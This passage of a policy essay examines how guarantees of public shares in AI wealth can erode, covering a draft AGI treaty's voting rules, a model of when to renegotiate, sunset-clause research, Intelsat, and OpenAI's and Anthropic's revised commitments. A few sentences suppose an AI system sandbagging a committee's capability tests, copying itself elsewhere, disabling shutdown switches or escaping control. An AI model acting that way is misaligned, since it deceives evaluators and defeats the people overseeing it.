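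A smaller dividend also makes it cheaper to buy people out. In June 2026, Walker, who was running for governor again, proposed ending the dividend with a single payment of $10,000 (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). That equals ten years of dividends at $1,000, but less than three years under the formula. People who expected lawmakers to keep paying $1,000 might reasonably take the offer, even though they would have refused it when the formula still set the amount.

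Drafters would make a comparable mistake with a public stake in AI if they protected a fund's shares but left its income to each year's budget. The fund could keep growing while governments spent the income on things other than payments to households. If drafters wanted households to receive the income, they would also have to protect a minimum payment, perhaps set as a share of the fund's income so that it could fall in a bad year.

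### The votes in a draft treaty for AGI

These three cases were chosen to illustrate different consent rules, so they can't show how often such rules hold. All three also come from countries with working courts and elections, where power shifted slowly or hardly at all. Still, Åland shows that a small group's veto can last, and India and Alaska show how people can lose an entitlement without anyone amending the provision that created it. Guarantees not yet signed can have the same kinds of gap.

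MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a voting system and includes a draft treaty. He describes the details as "almost certainly off-base" and offers them for others to criticize and improve. Nine founding countries would build AGI together and ban large training runs elsewhere. Votes would depend on equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would hold 15% combined. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, which mainly means not training frontier models themselves. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries would get votes.

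The United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, including amendments to the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. For these, the United States would need the agreement of at least five of the other eight founders, and any four founders could block a change.

Countries outside the founding group would have much less protection. The nine founders would hold 67% of the votes, just above two-thirds. Even if other countries bought all of the remaining equity, they would have 33%, a third of a percentage point too little for a veto. The treaty would promise countries in good standing a part of the profits, respect for their sovereignty and a fair share of newly valuable resources, but the founders could amend those promises without the consent of any country that relied on them. They could also decide that a country was no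 longer in good standing, and it would then lose both its benefits and its votes.

The other founders' protection depends on a clause in MacAskill's summary that requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions. The treaty text in his appendix omits this clause and requires only two-thirds of the votes. If only equity already held counts toward the total, the United States would start with 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. It could amend the treaty alone until other countries had bought more than one of the 23 percentage points for sale. Equity bought by companies would carry no votes, so the United States would keep this power if companies bought nearly all of those points. Requiring two-thirds of all 100 points would prevent this, as would adding the founders' clause to the treaty.

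MacAskill's plan backs up its votes with technical safeguards. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centers, half of which would be outside the United States. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), and six of the nine founders would have to agree to decrypt them. If these safeguards worked, the United States couldn't simply ignore a lost vote and run the AI itself. They would be less useful against an AI system that had already copied itself elsewhere or could disable the switches.

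The treaty is also meant to be temporary. Permanent arrangements would have to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The draft sets no default if the countries fail to agree by then. If the United States had gained the most from AGI, the other founders could be negotiating from a much weaker position, and countries outside the group from an even weaker one.

MacAskill acknowledges that a small founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks the United States might accept nothing broader. A narrower veto might be easier to obtain. The founders could keep control of everything else but need the consent of countries in good standing, as a separate group, to cut those countries' share of the profits or weaken the promise to respect their sovereignty. The Netherlands and Japan could press for this before signing, because the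 United States needs their help to make advanced chips. But as founders, they would need the protection less themselves.

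## Whether knowledge arrives before bargaining power moves

Countries that ask for a veto before signing have to decide what it should protect before anyone has seen AGI. If they wait, they will know more about what they need but may no longer be able to insist on it. Any review date carries the same risk, because it helps people only if they have learned enough by then to improve the terms and can still get the other side to agree.

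### A simple model of when to settle

A small model makes the trade-off easier to see, though it is only an illustration and its numbers are invented. Suppose people's leverage shrinks at a rate λ, so that a fraction e^(−λt) of it is left after t years. Uncertainty resolves at a rate μ, so by then people have learned a fraction 1 − e^(−μt) of what they need to know. Terms set in complete ignorance are worth a, and full knowledge would make them worth b more. Settling at time t is then worth

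e^(−λt) × (a + b(1 − e^(−μt))).

At the start, delay adds knowledge worth μb a year and loses leverage worth λa a year. Waiting therefore pays only if μb is larger than λa, or in other words if μ/λ exceeds a/b. As time passes there is less left to learn, so if waiting doesn't pay at the start, it never will. If it does pay, the best date is

t = (1/μ) × ln[b(λ + μ) / (λ(a + b))].

Suppose a and b are both 1, and people lose about a tenth of their leverage each year (λ = 0.1) and learn about two-fifths of what they still don't know (μ = 0.5). The best date is then about 2.2 years away, when the terms are worth 1.34, compared with 1 today. If people wait almost seven years, the terms are worth 1 again, and after nine years they are worth 0.81. If λ is 0.5 instead, people lose leverage as fast as they learn, so they should not wait.

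These figures assume that people have no guarantee until they settle. They could instead sign terms worth 1 now and schedule a review, with the old terms staying in force if the talks fail. As long as somebody enforces those terms and they keep their value, only the improvement depends on later leverage. The guarantee is then worth a + e^(−λt) × b(1 − e^(−μt)).

| Rate at which leverage falls (λ) | Best date to settle, with no earlier guarantee | Value | Best date to review a guarantee that continues by default | Value |
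| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 3.4 years | 1.53 | 4.8 years | 1.72 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 years | 1.34 | 3.6 years | 1.58 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 years | 1.14 | 2.5 years | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | Now | 1.00 | 1.4 years | 1.25 |

With that fallback, a review is worth having even when leverage falls quickly, but it has to come soon. A review after 20 years would capture about half of the possible improvement at the slowest rate in the table, and almost none at the fastest.

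AI progress may drive both rates, since people learn what AI does to an economy partly by watching it happen. If faster progress doubles both λ and μ, the best date to settle moves from 2.2 years away to 1.1, but the terms are still worth 1.34. If it doubles only λ, the best date is still about 1.1 years away, but the terms are worth only 1.14. Faster AI progress is therefore less of a problem if the public's learning speeds up equally.

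For convenience, the model assumes that leverage declines smoothly. λ could also stand for the yearly chance that people lose all their leverage at once, perhaps because an AI system escapes control or a few companies capture the legislature. The averages would be the same, but people who dislike risk would want to settle earlier than in the model. b covers only knowledge about which terms suit people. Learning who is going to win has the opposite effect, because the winner then has less reason to agree to anything.

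### What legislatures learn from a deadline

The model also assumes that people use what they learn. Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that sunset clauses mostly don't lead the US Congress to better-informed decisions, and that laws should normally have no expiry date.

One of her reasons is that Congress can amend a permanent law whenever it learns something. In 1993 it wrote into law a ban on travel to the United States by foreigners with HIV, and it removed the ban in 2008, after scientific opinion had changed. But the correction took 15 years, which is not very reassuring for people whose leverage is shrinking. At λ = 0.1, they would have lost more than three-quarters of it in that time.

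Kysar's argument about what happens at the deadline is stronger. Legislators may ignore better information and vote for what they already preferred, and interest groups regroup at every expiry date to defend their position. Lobbyists and members of Congress both profit from the repetition. Gersen hoped that repeated dealings would make lobbyists more honest, but Kysar says they can also lead legislators to serve the lobbyists' interests. She cites the early state sunset reviews and the "extenders", temporary tax breaks that Congress keeps renewing. Fewer than two dozen fairly minor federal tax provisions were about to expire in the early 1990s, while a congressional list from 2010 had 251.

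Interest groups can also shape what comes up for review. The proposed Sunset Act of 1977 would have put all federal programs on a five-year term, but lobbyists got tax breaks removed from it. AI companies might similarly accept a review of the public's 20% while keeping their own subsidies and permits off the agenda.

Deadlines can also distort the evidence. People squeeze their transactions into the period when a temporary tax cut applies, so the response looks larger than a permanent cut would produce. Even a one-time measure can change what people do afterward. Kysar describes a 2004 tax break that let American companies deduct 85% of certain dividends from their foreign subsidiaries. Congress's tax estimators expected it to raise revenue in the first year and lose revenue in every later year of their ten-year forecast, partly because companies would leave new earnings abroad and wait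 for another such break.

Kysar argues mostly from incentives and examples, and doesn't measure what legislators knew before and after a review. Many of her cases are tax provisions that Congress made temporary to keep their official cost down rather than to learn from them. She also accepts that her objections are weaker for emergency and experimental laws, and a first attempt to share AI income would surely be experimental. Her criticisms are a good reason to have an independent body collect and publish evidence before each review, so that legislators don't depend on lobbyists for it.

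Legislators may add expiry dates for reasons other than learning. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, tested whether a sunset clause helps a bill become law, using the Congress that sat in 2007 and 2008. Simply comparing bills with and without sunset clauses would mislead, because legislators may add the clauses to bills that are already in trouble. Fagan and Bilgel therefore used the number of children a legislator had, as something that affected the choice of a sunset clause but not the bill's prospects. They estimated the average effect on a bill's chance of passing at 60%, and at about 20% for the bills that had a sunset clause. The estimate depends on family size having no other influence on whether a legislator's bills pass, which is hard to check. If the estimate is roughly right, an expiry date wins votes whether or not anyone learns from it, which helps people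 who need a guarantee quickly.

Evidence on what happens to temporary laws is scarce. *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2018) examines how Israel's parliament, the Knesset, uses them. Temporary laws grew from 3.49% of the legislation passed by the first Knesset, elected in 1949, to 15.41% of that passed by the 19th, elected in 2013. Most of the temporary laws in the study had expired, contrary to a common belief that legislatures nearly always renew them. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) takes this as a sign that temporary laws may be useful for ending policies.

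A law can expire because it has done its job, because the evidence turned against it or because its supporters lost power, and a count of expired laws doesn't distinguish these reasons. American legislatures, by contrast, renewed about four-fifths of the boards and laws in the reviews that Baugus and Bose collected. The two samples contain such different laws that drafters can't use either to estimate how likely an AI guarantee would be to survive. In Shomrim's *The political turmoil*, an article about Israel's temporary laws, Bar-Siman-Tov says that governments sometimes use them to get past disagreements among their own members. A coalition that passes a temporary law for that reason has postponed an argument, and may have no plan to gather evidence that would settle it.

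### Intelsat

The members of Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications system, learned a great deal before they settled their permanent terms. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States and its allies reached those terms in two stages.

In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements for a communications satellite system. COMSAT, a company Congress had created in 1962, would manage the system, and each country's votes would be based on its expected use. The United States received 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 percentage points beyond the American share, so the Americans had to win some European support. For some of these decisions, the requirement dropped to 8.5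 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans alone could delay such a decision but not block it.

In return for a quick deal on favorable terms, the United States promised to negotiate definitive agreements later. The interim text required it to convene the talks and placed some limits on the result. For example, the definitive agreements had to protect members' investments and let every party contribute to policy.

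Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, the year the talks began. The members therefore negotiated with four years' experience of a working system. They agreed on a text in May 1971, after Japan and Australia proposed a compromise, and the agreement came into force in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, regardless of how much the United States used the system. It also moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat, with a transition lasting until 1979.

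An interim arrangement that favored the strongest member thus gave way to a more equal one, even though the United States had tried to prolong the interim period as much as possible. But everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The Europeans' leverage was growing, so in the model their λ was negative and waiting gave them both more knowledge and more power. People facing stronger AI, or facing the companies that own it, would instead lose power by waiting. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might refuse a similar trade over AGI if it expected its dominance to increase.

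The United States is the better comparison for people with shrinking leverage. It used its early control to choose geostationary satellites, which could serve developing countries through simpler ground stations, over the lower-orbit satellites AT&T was developing. After that, it cared less about how much influence it kept. People could likewise use their early leverage to settle what would be hardest to reverse, such as who owns the data centers and who can shut them down, and leave the payment formula to a review.

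Intelsat also shows that a review can take four years from the opening of the first conference to the date the new terms take effect. If leverage fell at λ = 0.1, people would finish talks of that length with about two-thirds of their initial leverage. At λ = 0.5, they would have 14% left.

### Dates and triggers

A fixed date is easy to apply, but it doesn't move if AI advances faster than the drafters expected. The draft treaty that MacAskill published with Forethought therefore sets the deadline for permanent terms at five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes sooner. If AGI arrived in 2030, the deadline would be 2035. If it arrived after 2040, the deadline would be 2045, even if that meant the countries had to agree on permanent terms before seeing AGI. The fixed date also prevents the interim terms from lasting forever if nobody declares that AGI exists.

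The trigger could still come too late. The draft defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks, at any level of expertise, more cheaply than the people who do them now. By the time AI met that standard, employers would have little economic reason to hire anyone, and the talks could go on for another five years. At λ = 0.1, people would keep 61% of whatever leverage they still had when the five years began, and at λ = 0.5 only 8%. The countries that signed the treaty might keep more of their leverage than their citizens would, because some of them make equipment that the chip industry needs and all the founding countries would have access to the shutdown switches.

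Someone also has to declare that the trigger has occurred, which the draft leaves to an expert committee if necessary. The United States would gain from a late declaration because the interim terms favor it, while countries hoping for better terms would want an early one. If the stronger party were an AI system with its own goals, it might deliberately underperform on the committee's tests.

Companies hold much of the evidence that such a committee would need. In late 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but outsiders couldn't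 check most of the reasons behind those conclusions. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so access didn't settle everything for METR either.

Better public measures would help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. A treaty could base a trigger on the first measure, but a company could influence the figure by choosing what to count as research.

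A simpler measure can miss important gains in capability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could make a model far more useful in that stage without reaching a limit based on loss.

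Another candidate is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but one plausible kind of error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date when models reach a trigger of, say, 200 hours by only about four months.

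Drafters could avoid relying on companies' private data by making wages' share of national income the trigger. Government statisticians can measure this share without anyone's permission, and it directly tracks one source of people's leverage. But the share may fall only after companies have learned to manage without workers, and official figures take time to appear. Over a two-year delay, people would lose 18% of their leverage at λ = 0.1 and 63% at λ = 0.5. One party would find it harder to postpone renegotiation if the guarantee reopened at the earliest of a fixed date, a capability threshold and a fall in wages' share.

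### How fast bargaining power might move

A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. Public models have gone from tasks of about an hour in March 2025 to tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, in just under two years they would be able to do tasks that take a person a working year. If a guarantee signed today had its only review in 2035, that review would come after 30 more doublings. Nobody can sensibly extrapolate that far, which is a good reason not to leave the only review until then.

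Progress may also be accelerating. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's assessment that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the speedup. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI.

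Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people might draw from this. The assessment strongly persuaded him that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but it persuaded him less that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down. The two possibilities call for different review dates. If automation only comes sooner, drafters can schedule the review a few years earlier. If it sets off an acceleration, people could lose most of their leverage between the trigger and the first meeting, and only terms already in force would protect them.

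However, the length of the tasks a model can complete is not the same as bargaining power, and models are much better at some kinds of work than others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, real work would trail the benchmarks by about a year and a half. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the delay could be longer.

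Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organizations will set the pace of social change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. The researchers also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which also transformed economies.

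If this view is right, companies will need workers and customers for longer, so λ is smaller and people can wait longer for a review. But slow organizations also delay the evidence. A legislature can't learn how AI affects hospital jobs until hospitals use AI widely, and it may itself be slow to act on what it learns. If λ and μ are both a fifth of their values in the first example, at 0.02 and 0.1, the best date to settle moves from 2.2 years to 11.

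The bottlenecks may also protect some kinds of leverage better than others. An AI company can use its models to lobby legislators or find weaknesses in other people's computers without waiting for hospitals to change. Workers could remain economically necessary while the government meant to enforce their guarantee loses leverage. The worst combination would be fast-moving companies and a slow-learning legislature. With λ at 0.5 and μ at 0.1, even a perfectly timed review raises the value of a guarantee that continues by default from 1 to only 1.07, so nearly all of that value has to come from the original terms.

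Drafters who don't know which view is right could schedule more than one review. Suppose the old terms continue if talks fail. If λ and μ are both 0.5, a review after two years raises the guarantee's value to 1.23, and one after 15 years adds almost nothing. In the slow case, where λ is 0.02 and μ is 0.1, the early review raises the value to 1.17 and the late one raises it to 1.58. A schedule with both dates would do reasonably well in both cases, although each extra review gives lobbyists another opportunity.

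The same schedule is dangerous if the terms lapse when talks fail. In the fast case, people who had to renegotiate everything after two years would end up with 0.60, instead of the 1 they would have kept under terms nobody could reopen.

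## What AI companies have done with promises they could revise

The danger of letting a company reopen its promises depends partly on what companies do when they can. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made promises about the wealth or control that advanced AI might bring, and both kept ways to change them. Two companies are a small sample, and because both answer to courts and regulators, we can't infer from their conduct how an AI system with its own goals would behave. But they are the kind of company that might one day owe people a fifth of its AI income, and they have far more bargaining power now than when they made their first promises.

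### OpenAI's limit on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, so it created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any returns above investors' caps would belong to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed investors and employees, so most of the money would go to the nonprofit.

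The company warned from the start that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". It negotiated the cap separately with each investor. Only board members with no financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions on payouts. The public, which was supposed to benefit, had no vote and had to rely on the board.

The first change seems to have come before the cap had cost any investor money. In 2019, OpenAI expected to give later investors lower multiples than the first ones, but in 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a post that collects what outsiders know about the cap, notes that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. After ten increases of 20%, a cap of 100 times the investment would become 619 times, so investors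 could collect about six times as much before the nonprofit received anything.

In October 2025, OpenAI removed the cap and gave investors and employees ordinary shares with no limit on their value. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the board's chair, Taylor (2025), valued this stake at about $130 billion and announced that the foundation would get more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone. To reach it, the share price has to rise more than tenfold after 15 years.

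A stake of $130 billion implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. Leaving aside dilution, anyone who had invested when it was worth less than $5 billion had made more than 100 times their money on paper. The cap was therefore just beginning to matter when OpenAI removed it.

Whether the foundation got a good price depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. The table assumes that the caps on all investors' and employees' returns would have totaled $1 trillion, an invented figure. It compares what the nonprofit would have received under those caps with the value of a 26% stake, ignoring the extra shares and any later dilution.

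| Total value to divide | Nonprofit under the original caps | Nonprofit after ten 20% increases in the caps | Foundation with 26% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | Nothing | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $3.8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Under the original caps, the foundation gains from the exchange if the total is below about $1.35 trillion and loses if it is above that. Under the increased caps, the break-even total is about $8.4 trillion. The reported 20% increases would therefore have removed much of the promise's value before the recapitalization replaced it.

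Taylor argues mainly that the exchange gives the foundation large resources before AGI arrives. Under the cap, the foundation might have waited decades for its first dollar, or never received one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also argued in May 2025 that a cap made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not when many strong companies were competing. If competition keeps any one company from becoming worth $10 trillion, a claim on profits above a very high cap may be worth little.

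Critics of the exchange can reply that the cap was meant for the case in which one company captured an extraordinary share of the world's wealth, which is also when people would most need a claim on that wealth. The foundation gave up much of that claim for a better payout in more ordinary futures, and the people it was supposed to benefit had no say in whether the terms were fair.

### What the attorneys general obtained

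OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of those states, who supervise charities, could speak for the public. OpenAI's first plan, published in December 2024, would have given the nonprofit shares but ended its control of the company. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings later issued a statement of no objection, after more than a year reviewing OpenAI's proposals.

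Both states also obtained commitments on safety and oversight, according to Cozen O'Connor's *CA And DE AGs Secure Safety And Oversight Commitments* (2025). The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model, and the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests when deciding questions of safety and security.

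The attorneys general therefore protected the nonprofit's control much better than its claim to profits above the cap. This may have been the right priority, because an independent board with control could still change how the company uses its money. But when the deal closed, the foundation's board and the company's board had nearly the same members. Critics, including the advocacy group Public Citizen, doubted that the foundation would overrule a company run by its own directors.

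The regulators were also negotiating against a deadline. SoftBank was leading a funding round of up to $40 billion and could cut its commitment to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of 2025. No investor could repeal the profit cap alone, but SoftBank could make it very expensive for OpenAI to keep. Microsoft had leverage too, because OpenAI needed its agreement to restructure. After the recapitalization, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, slightly more than the foundation.

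OpenAI would probably find the new commitments harder to change than the old cap, because it made them to attorneys general who can take it to court, but they can still be renegotiated. A researcher who had studied the company's governance told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure got in the way of selling shares to the public at a reasonable price. If the attorneys general refused, the October 2025 terms would presumably continue, so they have a much stronger position than the public had under the cap.

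### A deal that depended on AGI

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contained an unusual renegotiation trigger. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, it became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that licensing some technologies would fund the effort to build AGI, and that OpenAI could refuse any license that went against its mission. Microsoft would share in the income from technology developed before AGI, but the deal would not cover AGI.

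This made it very important to know what counted as AGI and who could declare that it existed. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a definition too vague for a contract worth billions of dollars. Willison (2026) followed the companies' attempts to deal with the problem in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

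| Date | Effect of AGI on Microsoft's rights | How the parties would know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | Its commercial rights cover only earlier technology | OpenAI's own definition |
| 2023, as later reported | The same | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the most the earliest investors could receive |
| October 2025 | It keeps its license to models and products, but loses exclusivity and its share of revenue | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel of experts verifies it |
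| April 2026 | No effect on its share of revenue, and no exclusivity left to lose | No declaration needed |

The October 2025 version made the AGI trigger more credible by giving verification to a panel that belonged to neither company, since OpenAI would have gained by declaring AGI early and Microsoft by disputing the declaration. But it also made the trigger much less powerful. Microsoft's license to models and products now ran until 2032 and included models developed after AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also gave up its first claim to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

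On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its license until 2032, but other companies could now receive one too. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of Microsoft's revenue, and OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider. The companies presented the changes as a way to give both more certainty and flexibility.

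OpenAI's and Microsoft's positions had changed a great deal since 2019, when OpenAI had about 100 employees and needed a partner that could pay for supercomputers. By early 2026, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to use large quantities of Amazon's chips. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft hinted it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action. Microsoft depended less on the old contract as well, because it now owned more than a quarter of OpenAI and could pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

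For the two companies, the renegotiation worked much as the coffee agreements did. Each had something the other wanted, the terms changed with their bargaining power, and neither walked away. But the original clause had also kept a commercial partner from using AGI, for the benefit of people outside the contract. Now Microsoft can use AGI if OpenAI builds it before 2032, and those people couldn't veto the change or ask for anything in return.

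The outcome isn't entirely bad for them. A nonexclusive license may spread control of the technology among more companies, and a fixed end date is harder to manipulate than a declaration of AGI. Still, it seems telling that the clause disappeared as AGI came to look close. Microsoft gave up almost nothing in 2019 by accepting an exception for a technology that many people thought was decades away, but by 2026 the exception could have determined who received billions of dollars a year.

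### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's best-known promise is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in 2023. The trust would have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It would hold a special class of shares, Class T, that let it elect a growing number of directors and eventually a majority of the board. Anthropic designed the trust to help the company balance the public's interests with those of its shareholders.

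Anthropic and the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust can change the arrangement together, but stockholders can also amend it without the trustees' consent. The trust's own lawyers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that this takes a large enough supermajority of stockholders. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power over the board. Anthropic reasoned that an experiment needs room for correction at first, but that over time there would be less need for changes and more at stake.

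A threshold that rises with the stakes is an attractive way to deal with early mistakes, but here the power to use it belongs to investors. A paper discussed by Fortune argues that Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's, partly because a supermajority of investors can abolish the trust. The concern is that guardians could override investors and then serve neither the investors nor the mission. Someone who wanted the trust to protect the public from investors would see the same provision as its main weakness.

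The trust gained its promised board majority on time but lost it the next month. It was due to have a majority by 2027, and in April 2026 the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, gave its appointees four of the seven seats. One of the four resigned in May, and in October the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that the trust had still not replaced him. Its appointees held only three of the six occupied seats, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

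loops also looked for the stockholders' power to override the trust in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document, and didn't find it. The power must therefore lie in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published at that point. A secret amendment rule makes it hard for the public to judge how secure a promise is, or to notice when someone is about to use the rule.

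Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing to sell its shares to the public, dated October 26, confirms that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the authorized directors. It also sets out a new class of stock, Class F, with a single share for a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic had asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' control.

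New shares can't dilute the 50.1% of votes that Anthropic's founders control, so their voting power doesn't shrink in step with their ownership. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the controlling vote is cast. If a majority of the founders can't agree, those votes split in the same proportions as the public's.

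The founders' power under Class F ends once fewer than three of the seven have been at the company for 90 consecutive days. Class T, which belongs to the body meant to check them, has no expiry date. Anthropic has in effect put a sunset clause on the founders' control rather than on the public's protection. However, the founders can decide when to leave, so they could keep their control throughout the period in which AI changes the economy.

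Until then, the trust may be less secure than its lack of an expiry date suggests. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree. Employees get their own class of stock, Class E, with votes on a few specified matters. If Mowshowitz is right, changing the trust now depends mostly on insiders who may believe in the company's mission, whereas in 2023 the worry was about investors. That could protect the trust from a shareholder who only wants higher profits, but it offers less protection if the founders and employees come to see the trust as an obstacle.

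Anthropic has also planned for the trust's shares to cease to exist. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL, reports that Anthropic says such provisions are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose. Once the founders' special share is gone, the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would make a quick takeover harder.

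The filing also contains promises about wealth. Anthropic has already put 846.8 million nonvoting shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, they would be worth about $75 billion. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million shares, so the seven pledges together come to roughly 8% of the company, or $120 billion. But the founders would choose what to do with their 80%, and neither promise gives any member of the public a right to be paid.

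Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought that Anthropic had left itself wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's bid for Twitter to illustrate what Anthropic's legal form allows. Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth, so its directors had a duty to shareholders to accept, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other considerations, so they could refuse such an offer if they wanted to.

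### A promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy faced the kind of test Kreps describes. In the policy, first published in September 2023, the company promised that if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training or delay release until the safeguards caught up. This promise concerned safety rather than wealth, but it had a clear revision rule. The board could change the policy without the consent of anyone outside Anthropic, but it had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust first, and the company had to publish any change before acting on it.

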